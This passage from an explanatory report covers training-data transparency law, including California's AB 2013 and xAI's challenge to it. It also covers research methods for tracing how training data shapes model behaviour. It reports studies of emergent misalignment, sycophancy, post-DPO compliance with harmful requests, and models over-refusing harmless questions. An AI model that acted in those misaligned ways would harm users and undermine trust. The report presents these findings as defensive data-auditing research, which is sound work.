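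A large newspaper could use such a list to check whether a developer had collected its pages, then compare the collection dates with its robots.txt file. A small blog is unlikely to appear on the list. The list also wouldn't help someone whose CV was on a large image-hosting site, because it names the site and not the people in its pictures.

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics it covers. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets and describe their purpose, size and types of data. They must also say whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, how they cleaned it, when they collected it and whether they used synthetic data. They don't have to say whether the people concerned agreed to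 the use of their data, and knowing that a developer bought a dataset doesn't show whether the seller asked those people for permission.

The law has no minimum company size, and Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) notes that the law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. The small company imagined earlier, which built its assistant from public data, would have to publish a summary if it offered the assistant to Californians. The summary could be accurate only if the datasets' makers had kept good records.

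The first summaries from leading developers are brief. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets from other companies, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary also gives around 2018 as the start of collection, and xAI's summary is similarly broad. It is useful to know that OpenAI trains on users' data and on text written by models. But an illustrator can't find out whether either company used a particular drawing, and a researcher can't see which public datasets were used, how much each one contributed or which models wrote the synthetic text. For Olmo 3, by contrast, anyone can look up how many prompts came from WildChat.

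### xAI's case against California

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has asked the courts to stop California from enforcing the law against it. As Popular AI explains, the company argues that the law forces it to speak about its products in violation of the First Amendment, that the wording is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial list of sources, xAI says, could show rivals what data to collect.

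California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like other disclosures companies must make, and that they help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. It also says xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on November 18. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

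California's point about trade secrets seems fairly strong for the summaries published so far, since it is hard to see how a rival could profit from learning that a chatbot's developer used public web pages. The trade-secret objection would carry more weight against a law that required exact proportions or filtering rules, which can take a lot of expensive testing to work out. Those details are also the most informative about what a model might learn to value, so the dispute matters more for future laws than for the current summaries.

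### Would longer lists be enough?

Orr argues that even detailed lists of sources would leave out the most important information, developers' reasons for their choices. For example, nobody outside a company knows how its crawlers decide which pages to collect first, and research suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked English sites. Orr adds that documentation usually makes a messy process look orderly in hindsight, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

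Earlier cases support much of this. A source list naming Common Crawl would not have revealed C4's list of banned words or the test scores that decided Olmo 3's mix of topics. Reasons alone would not have been enough either. Even if C4's makers had honestly explained that they wanted to exclude pornography, readers would still have needed Dodge's audit to learn how much African American English the word list removed.

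Orr's criticism also applies less well to consent. People who want to object to the use of their work first need to know that a developer has it, and they would learn more from a searchable list than from an account of the developer's reasoning. A summary that included both would be better still.

Developers have practical reasons to resist either kind of disclosure. Mahari and colleagues attribute the decline in documentation to the effort of tracing thousands of sources and to growing scrutiny over copyright. That scrutiny discourages record-keeping because a record that a website had refused permission may become evidence in a lawsuit, and a developer without one can more easily plead ignorance. A law that requires every developer to keep certain records reduces the advantage of not having them.

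Documenting the terms for old data takes real work, such as the hand checks behind the Common Pile. It should take much less for new data if developers save the terms when they collect each page. Common Crawl already stores dated copies of many sites' robots.txt files, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used them to reconstruct how restrictions had changed since 2023. A dataset's makers could attach the relevant rule to each page automatically. That would show what the website allowed when the page was collected, though someone who posted there might have wanted something different.

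## Which tests find what documentation misses?

A developer can learn from good records where each item came from and on what terms, but not what a model will learn from it. Argilla found the scoring fault in UltraFeedback by sorting the answers. Chehbouni and colleagues had to train models on Anthropic's data to discover the models' tendency to refuse harmless questions about African Americans. General methods now exist for both inspecting data and testing its effects, including search engines for whole corpora and experiments that compare models trained with and without the suspect data.

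### Searching a whole corpus

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built a platform that counts things such as duplicate documents or email addresses in a corpus and finds every document that contains a given phrase. They applied it to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes, including C4 and LAION-2B-en. The counting ran on a single machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory.

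The platform finds duplicates without holding all the text in memory by turning each document into a short code and counting the codes that recur. About half of the documents in LAION-2B-en and in RedPajama, a large text corpus, were duplicates. The caption "Front Cover" appears about a million times in LAION-2B-en. Dolma's creators used the project's early findings to fix a bug in their deduplication code.

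Search patterns can produce false matches, so the team read 100 random matches for each kind of personal information in each corpus. In C4, 92% of the phone number matches were real. In LAION-2B-en only 7% were, so an unchecked count would have been about 14 times the true number.

Search also finds only what someone thinks to look for. It works well for names, slurs and copied test questions, but thousands of pages can express an opinion without using any word that would identify it.

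### From an answer back to the data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead. It searches for the answer's exact phrases in all 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMo 2 32B learned from, including its fine-tuning and preference data. The search is fast because the system keeps an alphabetical index of the text that follows every position in the corpus, so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

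The system first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps the most unusual ones, which are those whose token frequencies multiply to the smallest number. A stretch of four tokens that each make up 0.1% of the corpus scores 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion, while four tokens at 1% each score one in 100 million. The system then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlaps, and ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the whole conversation. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 processors and 40 terabytes of disk.

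In one case, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the line "I'm going on an adventure". The system found the same line in fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn that a match like this doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

A document can also influence an answer without sharing any phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks up the matches, so OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source first. A stance is probably even harder to trace. If a model supports banning cars from city centres, tracing its phrases may lead to texts that happen to share its wording rather than the texts that gave it the opinion. Both tools also need the full training data, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models.

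### Estimating which examples mattered

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example, z, counted for slightly more:

influence of z = −(slope of the behaviour) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on z)

The loss is the penalty for predicting z badly. Each slope lists how much a quantity rises or falls as each model parameter increases. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total loss curves, and so how strongly the other examples keep the parameters from changing.

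Suppose a model has only one parameter. The loss on z has a slope of −2, so raising the parameter helps the model predict z. If H is 4, each unit of extra weight on z raises the parameter by 2/4, or 0.5. If the behaviour rises by 3 for each unit of the parameter, the influence of z is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5. A real model has billions of parameters, which makes H far too large to calculate, so researchers have to approximate it.

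In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested these estimates on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and the model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, running each version 12 times. Removing a random fifth changed little. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

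The most harmful-looking advice did not always matter most. Removing the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect. The rankings also depended on the model, since one model's scores helped filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores.

A text's influence also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of text about animal welfare, cites work in which concrete statements about companies' commitments influenced a model's predictions more than evaluative scorecards did. In its own training experiments, which measured how models reasoned about animals, moral assertions had more effect than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios. The findings are compatible, but a developer who had only the influence estimates might expect plain facts to change a model's values most.

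The estimates also tend to favour examples that superficially resemble the test question. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice that mentioned identity checks and privacy. Standard influence functions traced this answer to training text about legal terms and tax relief. The researchers got more relevant results by measuring influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents "evil", instead of on the wording of one answer. Both methods took nearly 20 minutes per 1,000 examples, not counting the work on H, so 100,000 examples would take more than 32 hours.

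*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that relying on one kind of method can give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Choosing the method before seeing any results would make that harder.

### Screening data before training

Chen and colleagues proposed a faster approach in 2025, based on what they call persona vectors. As Lambert explains, the method needs only a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. It builds the persona vector much as Blank's team built the steering vector in the owl experiments, by subtracting a model's average activations for answers without the trait from those for answers with it. The method then scores each training example:

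score = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

Here v is the persona vector. A high score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would, so training on it should push the model toward that trait. Training on an answer that is no more flattering than the model's usual ones should do little to make the model more flattering.

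Kowal and colleagues timed this at 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, or 57 seconds for a version that leaves out the model's own answer. A developer may not need a finished assistant for this screening, because *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found usable vectors in Olmo 3 after 0.22% of its pretraining.

Kowal's team tried the faster version on OASST1, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations. Training Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples with the safest vector scores gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Using less data may explain some of the lower evil score, since that score generally rose with the amount of data. The faster version also sometimes failed completely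 on faulty solutions to maths problems, which can cause the trait but look nothing like it.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from a company that studies the internal workings of models, extends the idea to preference data. OLMo 2 7B usually refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning. After DPO, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between the new compliant answers and the old refusals. They then looked for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction, changed the data, and repeated the DPO training:

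| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs that matched best | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Scoring the whole dataset with the vector cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a method related to influence functions and $500 for having a language model judge every pair. Those alternatives worked better when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but the vector worked best when they removed 30,000. The largest reduction came from removing four models' answers, which required a provenance record showing which model wrote each answer. The researchers could not have identified which four models to remove from that record alone.

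These scores can also be misleading. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) computed a sycophancy vector for each of three open models and used it to score the models' training data. Supervised fine-tuning datasets scored highest. This agreed with behavioural tests, in which the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before preference optimization as after it. But for two of the models, the top-scoring dataset consisted of maths word problems, such as calculating how much a man would spend taking three children to the pool.

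Some of the examples that score high for flattery are arithmetic problems with nobody to flatter, such as one about pool tickets. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to mention named people and use cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the vector may have partly captured a friendly tone. Filtering by score alone would delete a lot of harmless arithmetic, a problem anyone would notice after reading a few dozen of the top examples.

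A persona vector also requires someone to name the trait first. Goodfire tried to avoid this by grouping changes in the model's answers with the training pairs that resembled them. The researchers found from one group that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests, but they don't claim that the method would have found the formatting problem by itself.

### Training with and without the data

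The most direct test is to train the same model twice, with and without the suspect data, and compare the results. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee show why a plausible score cannot replace this test. They fine-tuned a midtraining version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full dataset. They then tried to remove seven traits, including bold text, politically liberal answers and a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid.

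For each trait, the researchers scored every example with several methods, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most traits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Refusal was the only trait that filtering clearly reduced. Models trained only on coding problems still gave liberal answers, and deleting every bold marker from the data didn't make the model use bold text in fewer answers.

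The same methods can work when the cause is narrow. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data lowered this to 13.9%, and removing the half with the highest estimated influence lowered it to 12.2%. Filtering with a probe of the model's activations lowered it to 2.7%, and filtering with a language model that read the examples lowered it to zero.

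Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo 3 had already picked up most of the seven traits in midtraining, so that almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring them out. By contrast, the behaviour Goodfire studied became common only in the stage whose data Goodfire searched. It therefore makes sense to test a model for a trait before a training stage as well as after it, because removing data from that stage may do little if the trait is already there.

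Small experiments are affordable but may not predict what happens in full training. Rosser and Lee's reduced model gave usable answers in only about half of their tests, compared with 98% for the published model. Effects can also grow with size, as they seemed to in Minder's experiments. Training shortcuts, such as fine-tuning only some of a model's layers, can also affect the results. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that an unsafe persona spread further beyond its training subject when only the earlier layers were fine-tuned than when only the deeper ones were.

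Repeating such a comparison on a leading model would cost far more than Tice's experiments did. A small comparison can show that some data can cause a problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the data is safe, or of how large the problem would be in a bigger model.

### Turning preferences into readable rules

Before running a comparison, a developer needs some idea of what to leave out. For preference data, a plain-language description of the labels can suggest candidates. Movva's method produces a list of features, while *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) searches for written principles that would reproduce judgements people have already made, reversing Anthropic's approach of giving a model principles to judge by.

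A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and suggests rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the method keeps the rules that agree with the labels more often than they contradict them.

The table shows how often people's choices followed three of the rules, with the share of pairs each rule applied to in brackets:

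| Prefer the answer that | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| has a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| puts neutrality before information | too few pairs | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

The rule about neutrality matters most for values. It would help to predict which answers people chose in PRISM, but in Chatbot Arena people more often chose the answer that the rule doesn't favor. A developer planning to combine the two datasets would want to know this before training.

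Findeis and colleagues stress that different sets of rules can explain the same labels equally well, and that annotators may not have used any of them. The language model might also have agreed with the annotators without any rules. To rule this out, the team reversed the labels in AlpacaEval. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels on its own, but with 66% when it followed rules that the method had extracted from other reversed pairs.

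In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use a language model to list reasons why a person might pick either of two options, before anyone has chosen. The model condenses these reasons into a small set of scales, such as privacy or respect for tradition, and compares options on each scale. Software then finds the matching direction in the options' embeddings. If a preference model uses only these directions, people can read in words what it has learned about them and correct it.

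In experiments with about 450 people each, these models predicted choices in moral dilemmas 8.1 percentage points better, and film choices 6.8 points better, than models limited to the same number of random directions. Chatbot answers, the kind of data relevant here, were harder to describe. Fifteen scales captured only 6.2% of the variation between answers, whereas ten captured 15.1% in the dilemmas. The researchers didn't test the chatbot scales on people.

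Readable descriptions can also be too persuasive. When people could delete the film model's wrong guesses about them, they clearly preferred the new description of their tastes, but the model's predictions did not improve. A developer should therefore check any list of rules against labels the method hasn't seen.

### A procedure for 100,000 pairs

Suppose the small company from earlier is about to train its assistant on a public preference dataset of 100,000 pairs. It should start by reading the data card, the original paper (including the footnotes), and any discussion of faults on the download page. From these it can note which model versions wrote the answers and under what system prompts. It also needs to know who chose between the answers, what instructions they followed, and what the dataset's makers removed. If one of those models is closely related to the company's own, subliminal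 learning is possible, and reading the pairs won't rule it out.

The next step is to measure every pair. Simple programs can count duplicates and compare the length and formatting of chosen and rejected answers, and a language model can mark refusals. The company should break these results down by source and by the model that wrote each answer, since a problem may come from just a few sources or models. It can then extract a list of rules from the labels and score the pairs for the traits it worries about most. At Goodfire's rate, scoring 100,000 pairs for one trait would cost about $8, not counting the work of building the vector.

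People should then read a random sample. The number of pairs they need is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the true share of faulty pairs, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. The company doesn't know p yet, so it should use 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 pairs. At two minutes each, that is 13 hours of reading. A dataset of a million pairs would need practically the same number. A margin of three points would take 1,068.

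If the readers find 40 faulty pairs among the 385, the estimate is 10.4%, plus or minus 3 points. They should agree beforehand on what counts as faulty, and record wrong labels separately from choices they disagree with. A second person should independently judge at least 100 of the same pairs, because low agreement would make the estimate much less certain than the 3-point margin implies.

A random sample can easily miss a small but important group of pairs. Movva's team reversed the labels on only about 0.4% of the data, yet this had a marked effect. A sample of 385 would miss a group that size entirely about one time in five. The readers should therefore also look at the 50 or so highest-scoring pairs for each trait and about 100 pairs from each small source. These extra pairs must be left out of the overall estimate because they aren't a random sample of the whole dataset.

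The company can fix obvious faults, such as duplicates or scores that contradict their own critiques, without an experiment. A small training comparison is worth running when the checks find a pattern that could change the assistant's values, such as a source where refusals nearly always lose, or when nobody knows who wrote a large part of the answers. The company should use its own model if it can afford to, or a smaller one from the same family, with the same training method and β. The comparison needs three versions of the data: the full set, one without the suspect pairs, and one without an equal number of random pairs.

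Training each version three times would show how much results vary by chance. The company can give every model, including the one it started from, the same contested questions, the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, and a test of the trait in question. If removing the suspect pairs changes the answers clearly more than removing random pairs does, the company has good grounds to drop or relabel the suspect pairs. If not, it can keep them but should run the same tests on the finished assistant, in case the effect appears only in full training.
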